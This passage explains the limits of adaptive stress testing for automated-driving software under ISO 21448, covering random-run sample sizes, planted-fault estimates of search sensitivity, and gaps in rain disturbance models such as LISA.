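According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the car industry standards body ASAM, a manufacturer's safety argument under ISO 21448 must show that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and that unknown hazardous scenarios are sufficiently unlikely. An AST search that finds no failures does not provide a probability for those unknown scenarios, because AST selects its disturbances and its runs are therefore not a random sample of what the vehicle will meet.

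If n independent random runs contain no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that the software fails in fewer than 1 of 100,000 passes through a scene, a tester would need 300,000 random runs without a failure, which would take about 150 hours at the speed of the rain study's random baseline. The result would apply only to that scene and the simulated rain.

A search that finds no failures is more informative if the tester knows how often the search finds failures that exist. The tester can measure this by planting faults in the software, such as a tracker that drops a car after two missed detections, and counting how many the search finds. Suppose that 20% of scenes contain a failure. If the search finds 90% of planted failures, a scene in which it finds nothing still has a 2.4% chance of containing a failure. If it finds only half, the chance is 11%.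 The search settings have to stay the same throughout, because the learning rate alone can greatly change how many failures a search finds.

Testing with planted faults can't reveal what the disturbance model leaves out. For example, LISA doesn't model water on the sensor's window, so a search that uses LISA can't find failures caused by it.
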